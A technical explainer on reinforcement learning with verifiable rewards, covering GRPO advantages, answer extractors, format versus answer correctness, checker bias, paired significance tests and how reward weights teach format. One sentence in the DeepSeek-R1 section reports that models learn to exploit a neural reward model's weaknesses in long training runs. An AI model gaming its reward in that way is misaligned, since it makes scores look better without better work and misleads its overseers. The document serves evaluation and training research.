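# Format correctness and answer correctness in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

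## How reinforcement learning with checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as arithmetic problems with a known answer. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open family of language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for chat models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like a response. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed function, which in *Tulu 3* gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

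Before a program can check a final answer, it has to find it in a response that may include a page of working. This is harder for a program than for a human examiner. The program uses a rule, such as taking the contents of the last `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a result. A rising score can therefore mean that the model is solving more problems, that it has started putting its answers where the rule looks for them, or both. A model can also become more accurate during training while getting worse at following the format a user asks for.

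### Base models and instruction-tuned models

RLVR can start from either of two kinds of model. The first is a base model, which has only been pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. For example, DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A base model continues the text it is given, so it may well answer a mathematics question in the style of similar web pages and then go on to write a new question.

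An instruction-tuned model has had further training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce them. The further training leaves the model with fairly settled habits about how to lay out an answer and when to stop. A base model usually has more of this left to learn, so it can gain more points from format alone. Researchers call reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model "zero RL".

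### One training step

Most recent work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant of it. A step begins with a batch of questions. For each question the current model samples a group of responses, known as rollouts. Group sizes vary a good deal: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question for a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, Guo and colleagues used 16, and *PreFT* (2026), a study of cheaper fine-tuning, used 4. The checking program then gives every rollout a reward, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

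Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A rollout's advantage is positive if it scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does.

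Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage rises to about +3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes.

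When all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Some recipes, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), therefore keep only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Faulty answer checking can also make all the rewards the same. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), lists the answer-extraction code among the first things to inspect when a run's reward stays at zero.

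The step ends by updating the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. To keep the change small, clipping limits how much the algorithm can gain from changing a response's probability in a single update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. Many later recipes omit the penalty. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base in this way for 10,400 steps, each using 512 rollouts from 32 questions.

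When only the outcome earns a reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the multiplication in the second line and the box around the result receive the same credit, whichever of them decided the score. Suppose that all 16 rollouts in the earlier group reach the right answer, but only 4 put it in a box, and the grading program reads only boxed answers. The rewards are again four ones and twelve zeros, so twelve correct solutions get an advantage of −0.58 only because their answers are not in a box.

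### What an answer checker does

An answer checker is the whole program that decides whether a response is right. It works in a few steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. A model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 3 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 6 rolls. One response calculates that 3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 6 = 18, and ends with "The answer is 18." Another response has the same working, word for word, but its last line is `\boxed{18}`.

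The checker first searches for the answer marker, the agreed sign for the final answer. This can be a box, four hash signs before the number, or a pair of answer tags around it. A checker that reads only boxes searches for the last `\boxed{` in the text. The box function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, part of a library for training models, does this and returns nothing if there is no box. The response that ends "The answer is 18." has no box, so this checker stops here and counts the response as wrong.

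For the other response, the checker extracts the string "18" from between the braces. The part of the program that finds and extracts this string is the extractor. The checker then normalises the string by removing differences that should not matter, such as stray spaces or the comma in 1,800. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer, which is also 18, so the response passes.

More complicated answers are harder to normalise and compare. Math-Verify, an open-source checker, converts both the extracted answer and the reference into computer algebra expressions before comparing them, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A reward function for competition mathematics in the PyTorch documentation reads answer tags and checks for mathematical equivalence if Math-Verify is installed, but otherwise compares the plain strings. As a result, two ways of writing one half, such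 as 1/2 and 0.5, may match only on machines that have Math-Verify.

The box-only rule is one choice among several, and the two responses about the baker fare differently under each.

| Where the checker takes the answer from | "The answer is 18." | `\boxed{18}` |
|---|---|---|
| The last box only | wrong | right |
| A number after the phrase "The answer is" | right | wrong |
| A number after four hash signs and a space | wrong | wrong |
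| The last number in the text | right | right |
| The last box or, failing that, a stated answer | right | right |

*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes both the phrase rule and the last-number rule in its test configuration, the first as a strict option and the second as a flexible one. The official scoring code for GSM8K, a widely used set of multi-step grade-school word problems, uses the hash-sign rule. *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026) points out that a dollar sign between the hashes and the number is enough to make a correct answer fail under this rule. The extractor in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) looks first for the last box, even one without braces, and falls back on phrases such as "the final answer is". A looser rule finds more of the correct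 answers but can also pick up a number that the response never offered as its answer.

GSM8K answers are easy to check because they are all numbers. *Tulu 3* used the 7,473 GSM8K training problems with the last-number rule as one of three sources of reward, and the 8B model's score on the GSM8K test rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection, and its answers include fractions and algebraic expressions that have many equivalent forms. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the answer is a letter. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more options, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

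A multiple-choice letter needs little normalising, but finding it in the response is no easier. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) quotes two real responses to an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A model that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics ended with `\boxed{B}`. Both are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers credits only the trained model. Lyu collected four public extractors for multiple choice. Two read only the last box, one from the developers of Qwen2.5-Math generally tries the box and then letters in the text, and one from OpenAI requires a line of the form "Answer: B".

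### What "format" can mean

The word "format" covers at least four properties of a response, and a response can have any one of them without the others.

Format correctness can refer to a response's overall structure, such as whether the reasoning is between think tags and the answer is between answer tags. A program can check this without access to the right answer. In the training software of Guo and colleagues, the format checker and the answer matcher are separate components.

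"Format" often refers only to where the final answer appears, which is the difference between the two responses about the baker. A box-only extractor accepts a response with a box at the end, even if the response has no tags.

The program must also be able to parse what it finds in that place. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), some answers have the wrong brackets, such as `\boxed<Paris>`. The paper's strict scoring finds no answer there, while its more lenient scoring extracts "Paris". *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) includes a GSM8K response in which the 4B model Nemotron-Mini correctly works out $18 but ends its output with a stray "1}", and the checker took the answer to be 1. After GRPO training, the same model ended cleanly with 18, and the checker marked it right. This one hand-picked example doesn't show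 how common the fault is, but it does show that an answer can go from being marked wrong to being marked right without any improvement in arithmetic.

Finally, a response has to stop after giving its answer. If it reaches the length limit before the answer, there is nothing to extract, and if it continues past the answer, a rule that takes the last number may pick up an irrelevant one. *Tulu 3* applied a 10-point penalty to any response that did not end on its own. In Lyu's tests, nearly all outputs of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no such training, ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

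From a score alone, it is easy to confuse answers in the wrong place with answers cut off by the token limit. *CleanScore* (2026), a study of benchmark audits, ran Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a limit of 320 tokens and a parser that expected a set phrase. The model hit the limit on 29.8% of the questions and wrote the phrase on only 8.8%, because it usually put its answers in boxes. With 768 tokens and a parser for boxes, its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 93.0%, and that of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 47.5% to 69.5%, without any change to the models. Because the limit and the parser changed together, we can't determine how much each contributed to the 22-point gains.

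A check for one of these properties may well miss a failure in another. If a response has its working in think tags and "a dozen and a half" in the answer tags, it passes a tag check, but an extractor that needs digits finds nothing to compare. A response with no tags and `\boxed{18}` on its last line fails the tag check but gets full marks for accuracy. A statement that a model "learned the format" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which check the model passed.

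### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

Many later reward designs derive from the one that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Guo and colleagues describe two models. DeepSeek-R1 went through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is simpler and more instructive here, because reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. In the prompt template, the researchers asked only for reasoning inside think tags and then an answer inside answer tags, so that they could watch how the model's reasoning developed without further guidance.

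DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For mathematics problems, the accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For multiple-choice questions it depended on the chosen option, and for programming problems on whether the code passed a set of tests. The model received the format reward for putting its reasoning between think tags. The researchers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had found that a model learns to exploit a neural reward model's weaknesses in long training runs. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

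The names of the accuracy and format rewards are a little misleading, because the accuracy reward also depended on format. For mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a specified format, such as in a box, so that the rules could verify it. The format reward dealt with the think tags. Rewarding the tags did not amount to training the model to follow instructions generally. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, DeepSeek-R1-Zero satisfied every constraint on 46.6% of the prompts, compared with 83.3% for the finished DeepSeek-R1.

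Later methods kept the same basic design but changed how the rewards were weighted. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained the base models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with an almost identical template and 16 rollouts per prompt. For questions with a known answer, they gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and added 0.5 for correct format. A right answer without the tags therefore scores 1 and a wrong answer with them scores −0.5, whereas adding two rewards of one point each would give both responses the same score. The weighting affects what a model learns first. *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the format reward, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration, and rewarded only correctness. The reward still depends on format, however, if the correctness check accepts an answer in only one place.

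## Measuring format and answer separately

An evaluator can distinguish improvement in a model's answers from improvement in where it places them by recording three yes-or-no marks for each response instead of a single mark of right or wrong.

### Three marks for each response

The format mark is yes if the response contains the requested format, such as a number after four hash signs, even if the number is wrong. The marked-value mark is yes if the value in the requested place matches the reference answer. The committed-answer mark is yes if a careful reader would say the response settles on the right answer, wherever that answer appears.

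Take the baker with 18 rolls left, and suppose the prompt asks for a box. A response that ends "The answer is 18." gets no, no and yes. One that ends `\boxed{18}` gets yes three times, and one that forgets the rolls sold and ends `\boxed{24}` gets yes, no and no. Averaging each mark over all the responses gives three rates:

- format rate = responses with the requested format / all responses
- strict accuracy = responses whose marked value is right / all responses
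- answer-correct rate = responses whose committed answer is right / all responses

A program can usually set the first two marks, but some format requests are too loose for pattern matching. *ReFormBench* (2026), a benchmark of format correction, uses two language models as format graders. They are instructed to ignore any hint about which model wrote the answer, and to fail a response for a single clear use of a forbidden structure. The third mark takes the most work because someone has to read the response, so its average is usually estimated with lenient accuracy.

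The format rate can differ from the extraction rate, even when both concern the same answer marker. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give a number after four hash signs for each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Before any reinforcement learning, the model complied in 95.45% of its responses, but the strict extractor found a number in only 84.08%. All 150 responses that made up the difference had a currency sign in front of the number. An evaluator who logged only extraction failures would have concluded that the model ignored the request in 15.92% of responses, when it did so in 4.55%.

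### A worked example

A marked value can be right only if there is one, so the three marks allow six combinations. If the marked value and the committed answer always agree, only four remain, and they fit in a two-by-two table. Here are invented counts for 1,000 responses before and after training, on the same questions:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted | 400 → 690 | 100 → 260 | 500 → 950 |
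| Unformatted | 300 → 20 | 200 → 30 | 500 → 50 |
| Total | 700 → 710 | 300 → 290 | 1,000 |

Strict accuracy, the top-left cell, rises from 40% to 69%. The format rate, the total of the top row, rises from 50% to 95%. The answer-correct rate, the total of the left column, rises only from 70% to 71%, a gain of ten correct answers in a thousand. Someone who saw only strict accuracy would wrongly think the model had become far better at mathematics.

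It helps to write strict accuracy as a product:

strict accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among extracted answers

If the extractor can read every formatted response, the product is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 before training and 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.69 afterwards. The second factor falls from 80% to 72.6%, even though the model answers slightly more questions correctly after training.

The reason is that the two percentages describe different sets of responses. Before training, the formatted responses were right 80% of the time and the unformatted ones 60% of the time. Training added a net 450 responses to the formatted group, 290 right and 160 wrong, and their accuracy of about 64% lowered the group's average. If the model had learned to format every response and changed none of its answers, accuracy among extracted answers would have fallen further, to 70%. So a fall in this factor is no evidence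 that the model has become worse at the task, nor is a rise evidence that it has improved.

### What to do with missing answers

The measured change in accuracy in this example also depends heavily on how responses with no extractable answer are counted. Counting them as wrong gives a gain of 29 points, dropping them gives a loss of 7.4 points (from 80% to 72.6%), and counting them as right gives a loss of 16 points (from 90% to 74%).

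*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) scores eight models tested in Indian languages under these three conventions and a fourth that credits failed extractions at the rate of random guessing. Aya-Vision-8B's accuracy fell 13.2 points more from English to the Dravidian languages than from English to the Indo-Aryan ones. About two-thirds of that difference depended on how the study scored failed extractions, which were much more common in the Dravidian languages.

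Lyu counts a missing answer as wrong rather than dropping it, because an extractor that could skip items might raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. This convention is safer, but it makes the score depend partly on the extraction rate. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of models working with compressed language, therefore reports an extraction-rate audit alongside its accuracies. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, Gemma-4-E4B's extraction rate rose 38.7 points from 49.2% when its outputs became shorter, so some of its apparent improvement came from the extractor. The study does not report such gains where the starting rate is below 95%, as it was for 45 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

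None of the conventions recovers the answer-correct rate. In the worked example, the formatted responses alone show only that the rate was between 40% and 90% before training and between 69% and 74% afterwards. The change could be anything from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 34. To narrow this range, a person or a program has to read the unformatted responses.

### Splitting a gain into two parts

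A lenient extractor can do this reading cheaply, since it needs only the stored outputs. Suppose for now that it finds the committed answer every time, so that lenient accuracy equals the answer-correct rate. Write S for strict accuracy, L for lenient accuracy and G for the gap between them, L − S, with 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it. Then S = L − G for each model, and

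S₁ − S₀ = (L₁ − G₁) − (L₀ − G₀) = (G₀ − G₁) + (L₁ − L₀)

The gain in strict accuracy equals the gain in lenient accuracy plus the reduction in the gap between the two. In the example, lenient accuracy rises by 1 point and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 2, so strict accuracy rises by 1 + 28 = 29 points. Chang and colleagues use this identity to explain gains in their own training runs. Lyu does the same subtraction for released models and calls the reduction in the gap, here 28 points, the format gain. The format share is the format gain divided by the reported (strict) gain, here 28/29, or about 97%.

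A format share is unstable when the reported gain is small. Suppose a second benchmark has a reported gain of 0.5 points and a format gain of −1 point. Its format share is −200%, and a plain average of the two benchmarks' shares would be about −52%, a meaningless figure. Lyu instead divides the total format gain by the total reported gain, which here gives 27/29.5, or about 92%. A share can also exceed 100% if accuracy rises under the strict extractor but falls under the lenient one.

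The identity behind "28 + 1" holds for any two extractors, even if the lenient one picks numbers at random, because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. It therefore doesn't show that learning the format caused 28 points of improvement and learning mathematics caused one. To find out what would have happened if the model had learned only the format, researchers have to train models under different rewards and compare them.

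Even the lenient gain isn't purely a gain in problem-solving. In a pilot by Lyu with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, accuracy under the lenient extractor rose 12.4 points after reinforcement learning. But the extractor found no answer in 45.2% of the base model's outputs, compared with 24.2% of the trained model's. When it did find one, the two models were right 55.8% and 56.7% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from stating a readable answer more often, which the subtraction counts as better answers. One could instead call it a format gain, though a user who gets no answer has not been helped.

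For the gap to represent recovered answers, the two extractors must also be compatible. Chang and colleagues require the lenient extractor to return the same value as the strict one whenever the strict one finds a value. Their main lenient extractor meets this condition because it takes the number after the hash signs and uses the last number in the text only if there is none. A plain last-number rule doesn't meet it. In one GSM8K configuration in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, the strict rule found nothing in 266 test outputs, while the last-number rule found a number in every output. According to the study, however, such a rule can also replace a correct strict answer with a wrong one.

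### Why two averages are not enough

Someone who has a format rate of 50% and an answer-correct rate of 70% may want to know how many responses had both properties. The two averages don't determine this. At one extreme, every formatted response is right, and the share with both is 50%. At the other, the unformatted half contains as many of the right answers as it can hold. That uses up 50 of the 70 points and leaves 20% for the formatted half. In general, for a format rate F and an answer-correct rate A,

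max(0, F + A − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(F, A)

Multiplying the two rates gives 35%, which is the share of responses with both correct format and a correct answer only if formatted and unformatted responses are equally accurate. In the worked example the share is 40%, because the formatted responses were more accurate. The bounds on the share tighten as either rate approaches 100%. After training, with rates of 95% and 71%, the share must be between 66% and 71%.

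Multiplying lenient accuracy by the format rate can give a poor estimate of strict accuracy for a model that rarely uses the format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) logged strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the rate of a valid answer wrapper (answer tags or a box) separately. Strict accuracy was approximately the product of the other two, with an error of at most 2.5 percentage points. But for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the product was 2.5% and strict accuracy was 5.0%, so the approximation missed half of the score. This model wrapped its answer in only 9.2% of its responses, but more than half of those were right, compared with 27.5% of all responses. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for strict accuracy runs from 2.3% to 10.5%, so the model's long-run rate may well be closer to the product. For the responses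 collected, no approximation was needed, because those that were both wrapped and right could have been counted directly.

This approximation is easy to confuse with the exact product given earlier, which multiplies the extraction rate by accuracy among the extracted answers. The approximation instead multiplies the format rate by accuracy among all answers. An evaluator who stores the format and answer marks for each response needs neither product, and can check whether the correctly formatted responses were to the easier questions.

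### Checker bias

So far the lenient extractor has been perfect, and real ones are not. An answer checker can err by giving credit to a response whose committed answer is wrong (false credit), or by withholding it from one whose committed answer is right (missed credit). If both are shares of all responses, then

checker bias = false credit − missed credit

score = answer-correct rate + checker bias

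measured gain − gain in the answer-correct rate = bias after training − bias before training

The strict checker in the worked example never marks a wrong answer as correct. It rejects 300 right answers before training and 20 afterwards, so its bias goes from −30 points to −2. This 28-point change accounts for the whole difference between the strict gain of 29 points and the true gain of 1.

Lenient checkers both miss correct answers and give undeserved credit. Chang and colleagues found responses that stated the correct answer and then repeated a quantity from the question, so the last-number rule missed the answer. In another case, the rule gave credit for a constant at the end of an expression the model never evaluated. Math-Verify extracted 3 from responses whose final answer was −3.5. Such errors can cancel in the average. If a checker wrongly credits 5% of responses and wrongly rejects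 another 5%, the overall score is right, but one response in ten is graded incorrectly.

A bias distorts the comparison of two models only if it differs between them, because a constant bias cancels out of the gain. Lyu gives an example with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a model trained from it, on 500 MMLU questions. A loosely written extractor found an answer in 80.4% of the base model's outputs and 99.8% of the trained model's, and the measured gain was 14.2 points. Lyu's main extractor, which accepts only explicitly stated answers, found one in 93.4% and 96.0% of the same outputs, and the measured gain was 3.8 points, so the looser patterns had made the comparison less fair. For his main analysis, Lyu therefore required the lenient extractor to find an answer in at least half of each model's outputs, at rates no more than 20 points apart.

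Some responses are hard for any checker to grade because they contain two answers. The two-by-two table leaves out these cases, in which the marked value differs from the committed answer. One model in the study by Chang and colleagues correctly derived −50 and boxed it, but then wrote 50 after the hash signs that the prompt had asked for. A strict checker marks this wrong, while a checker that reads the whole response may mark it right. Neither is obviously mistaken, since the model didn't withdraw either answer. Running more checkers won't settle which is right, since they may agree only because they share a rule.

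### Labelling a sample by hand

To estimate a checker's bias, people have to read and label some of the responses. A simple random sample is inefficient because most responses are easy and all the checkers agree on them. A better method is to group the responses by the checkers' verdicts, draw a random sample from each group (a stratum), and weight each label by the number of responses it represents.

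Suppose that a real, imperfect lenient checker also gives the pre-training model in the worked example a score of 70%. The verdicts form three strata, and annotators read 30 responses from each:

| Checkers' verdicts | Responses | Weight per label | Labelled right | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and lenient both right | 400 | 13.3 | 30 of 30 | 400 |
| Only lenient right | 300 | 10 | 28 of 30 | 280 |
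| Neither right | 300 | 10 | 2 of 30 | 20 |

The estimated answer-correct rate is 700 in 1,000, or 70%. The lenient checker gives about 2% false credit in the second stratum and about 2% missed credit in the third, so its bias is close to zero. An unweighted average of the 90 labels would have given 67% (60 right out of 90).

Chang and colleagues labelled 625 responses in this way. Two annotators first recorded each response's committed answer without seeing the reference answer, the model's name or any checker's verdict. They saw the reference only after these readings were locked, because a reader who knows the reference answer tends to find it in the response. If a response explicitly withdrew an answer and corrected it, the correction counted. If it gave two answers and withdrew neither, the annotators did not choose one just because it matched the reference. A third person reviewed disagreements,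 and cases that remained unclear stayed in the data as "unresolved". Counting all unresolved cases as wrong, and then all as right, gives a range for the answer-correct rate. Before the third person's review, the two annotators agreed about correctness on 92% to 97% of responses, depending on the model.

Careful labelling of a small sample still leaves a lot of uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, the estimated gain in committed answers from 166 labels was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −27 to +30. This interval is deliberately conservative because it has to hold for all the strata at once. The labels were enough to show that the much larger strict gain overstated the improvement, but not to show whether the answers had improved at all.

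Language models can read more responses than people can, for less money. Lyu had two models read 2,720 multiple-choice responses, without telling them the right answer or which model had written each response, and used a third to settle disagreements. Where his extractor had found no answer, the reading models found the right one in 39.1% of the base models' responses and 52.2% of the trained models'. The extractor was therefore slightly biased against the trained models. Lyu estimated this bias from the sample and used it to correct the gain on the full set of questions, which keeps the precision of the larger set. No person has checked these readings, and language models may share errors that human readers would not make.

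### Comparing two models on the same questions

Even with error-free grading, a gain of one point on 1,000 questions might be luck. How likely this is depends on how many individual answers changed, which again can't be recovered from the averages. The answer-correct rate would rise from 70% to 71% whether the model gained 10 right answers and lost none or gained 110 and lost 100.

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two models differ. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, describes the exact version. If the models are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Ten gains and no losses give a two-sided p-value of about 0.002. With 110 gains and 100 losses, the p-value is about 0.53, which is no evidence of a difference.

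The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the size of the gain. It draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, keeps both models' marks for each question drawn, and recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, this is roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points with 10 gains and no losses, and −1.8 to +3.8 points with 110 gains and 100 losses. If each question has several responses, the procedure should draw questions with all their responses, since responses to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The same draws can be used for the strict gain, the lenient gain and the shrinkage of the gap, so that the accounting identity holds in every repetition.

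Keeping the results paired matters more than choosing between the paired bootstrap and McNemar's test. In simulations in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paired bootstrap and the standard McNemar test each detected a real difference about 79% of the time, and the exact McNemar test did so about 3 percentage points less often. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired comparisons, uses the exact test when the models differ on fewer than 25 questions and an approximation otherwise. It reports a bootstrap interval in both cases.

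An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equal. In its analysis of prompts, *Answer First, Reason Later* treats an interval as inconclusive if it includes zero and extends beyond 3 points in either direction. The interval from −1.8 to +3.8 is inconclusive by that standard.

### Variation between training seeds

All of these intervals describe two fixed models, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the same training were repeated with a different random seed. In the GRPO runs of *WinDOM* (2026), which trains 4B models to locate items on a screen, the starting weights were identical, and the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model saw, their order, and the sampling of rollouts. Across three seeds, accuracy on the study's own test set varied by only 0.9 points. *QLPO* (2026) also repeated GRPO training with three seeds and found standard deviations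 in average accuracy of 0.5 points for a 7B model and 0.7 points for a 3B model.

Format rates can vary much more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35B model that differed only in their seed. The share of responses that never gave the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, although all three models consistently reasoned in Greek, as intended. In their five-seed experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chang and colleagues found that format adherence fell sharply in four seeds and rose slightly in the fifth. With one seed per condition, a researcher could have reported either result with a narrow interval around it.

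A study of format therefore needs several training runs per condition and should report each one, along with the mean and standard deviation. Testing one trained model with three wordings of the prompt is also useful, but it counts as one run. When computing time is limited, an extra seed is often more useful than extra test questions, because more questions only narrow the confidence interval for one model's score.

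### Logging the marks

The measurements in this section need only one row per response if the evaluator also keeps the full text. Anyone can then apply a second extractor without rerunning the model. The row should include why generation stopped, so that the evaluator does not mistake answers cut off by the length limit for formatting failures. In the following pseudocode, the committed-answer mark stays empty except in the labelled sample.

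```
rows = []
for train_seed in training_seeds:
  for model in [start_model, trained_model[train_seed]]:
    for q in questions:                       # same questions for every model
      text, stop_reason = generate(model, q.prompt)

      marked  = strict_extract(text)          # None if nothing is found
      lenient = marked
      if lenient is None:
          lenient = fallback_extract(text)    # also None if nothing is found

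      rows.append({
        question: q.id, model: model, train_seed: train_seed,
        text: text, stop_reason: stop_reason,
        format_present:  has_requested_format(text),   # ignores correctness
        extracted:       marked is not None,
        marked_right:    marked is not None and equal(marked, q.answer),
        lenient_right:   lenient is not None and equal(lenient, q.answer),
        committed_right: None,
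        label_weight:    None })

for stratum in group(rows, by=[model, marked_right, lenient_right]):
  sample = random_sample(stratum, at_most=30)
  for row in sample:
    row.committed_right = blind_label(row)    # yes, no or unresolved
    row.label_weight    = size(stratum) / size(sample)
```

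## What each reward design teaches about format

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for one question. Two have the requested format and the right answer, one has the format but a wrong answer, three have the right answer without the format, and two have neither. Under GRPO, the same eight rollouts can train the model toward quite different behavior, depending on what earns the reward.

### Five rewards for the same eight rollouts

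A strict answer reward gives one point if the right answer is in the requested place. A lenient answer reward gives one point for the right answer anywhere in the response. A format-only reward gives one point for the correct format, whether or not the answer is right. An additive reward gives one point for the correct format and another for the right answer.

A gated reward gives credit for format only when the answer is correct. One way to build it is to multiply the format score by the answer score, which is equivalent to the strict reward. The other way is to give one point for a correct answer anywhere in the response, plus a bonus point if that answer is also in the requested format.

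Under the strict reward, two of the eight rollouts succeed. That is a quarter of the group, as in the earlier example with 16 rollouts, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The same calculation for each design gives:

| Reward | Formatted, right (2) | Formatted, wrong (1) | Unformatted, right (3) | Unformatted, wrong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, or format × answer | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
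| Lenient | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Format only | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Additive | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Answer + gated bonus | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 | −1.12 |

The average advantage of the three formatted rollouts minus that of the five unformatted ones shows roughly how strongly a reward encourages correct formatting. Subtracting the average for rollouts with wrong answers from the average for those with right answers gives the same estimate for correctness.

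| Reward | Formatted minus unformatted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, or format × answer | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Lenient | 0.14 | 2.07 |
| Format only | 2.07 | 0.14 |
| Additive | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Answer + gated bonus | 0.94 | 1.79 |

The strict reward, which researchers usually call an accuracy reward, trains format more than accuracy in this group. A model can therefore raise its score a good deal by putting its answers in the required place. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, an ordinary GRPO run gained 31.1 points under strict scoring and 10.5 points when correct final answers counted wherever they appeared.

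The lenient reward is almost neutral on format. It gives a small push of 0.14 toward the format only because the formatted rollouts happened to be correct slightly more often (two out of three) than the unformatted ones (three out of five).

The additive reward gives format and answer correctness equal weight, so a formatted wrong answer gets the same advantage as an unformatted right one. This tie holds only if a right answer earns its point wherever it appears in the output. Many recipes instead add the format reward to a strict answer reward, which credits a right answer only if it is in the required format. A formatted right answer then earns 2 points, a formatted wrong answer earns 1, and any unformatted answer earns 0. The formatted wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.44, while the three unformatted right answers each get −0.73.

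Published additive rewards vary in how much weight they give to format. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, a correct GSM8K answer earns 2 points, and five smaller items, such as having all the tags and a non-empty reasoning block, add up to another 1.7. A response with perfect format and a wrong number can therefore earn 1.7 of the 3.7 points. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) gives format less weight, with 1 for the answer and 0.1 for each of two format checks.

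A weight of 0.1 breaks the tie in the group of eight. The unformatted right answers now get +0.69 and the formatted wrong answer gets −1.15, while the formatted right answers still get slightly more than the unformatted ones, at +0.89. However, this works only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

### When a small format weight stops being small

Now suppose that all eight answers are wrong and four of them are formatted. If format is worth w points, the rewards are four w's and four zeros. The mean is w/2 and so is the standard deviation, and a formatted rollout gets

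(w − w/2) / (w/2) = +1

while an unformatted one gets −1. The weight has cancelled out. Whether format is worth 1 point or 0.1, these wrong answers teach format at full strength. The same thing happens when all eight answers are right.

On hard problems, all the attempts in a group often fail. Verma's *What Broke & Why* describes a 32B model trained on competition mathematics with eight attempts per prompt and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On about 70% of the steps every attempt failed, so the model learned nothing from them. If the reward had included 0.1 points for format, each failed group with some variation in format would have produced advantages as large as those from a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model would then have spent much of its training on format, despite the small weight.

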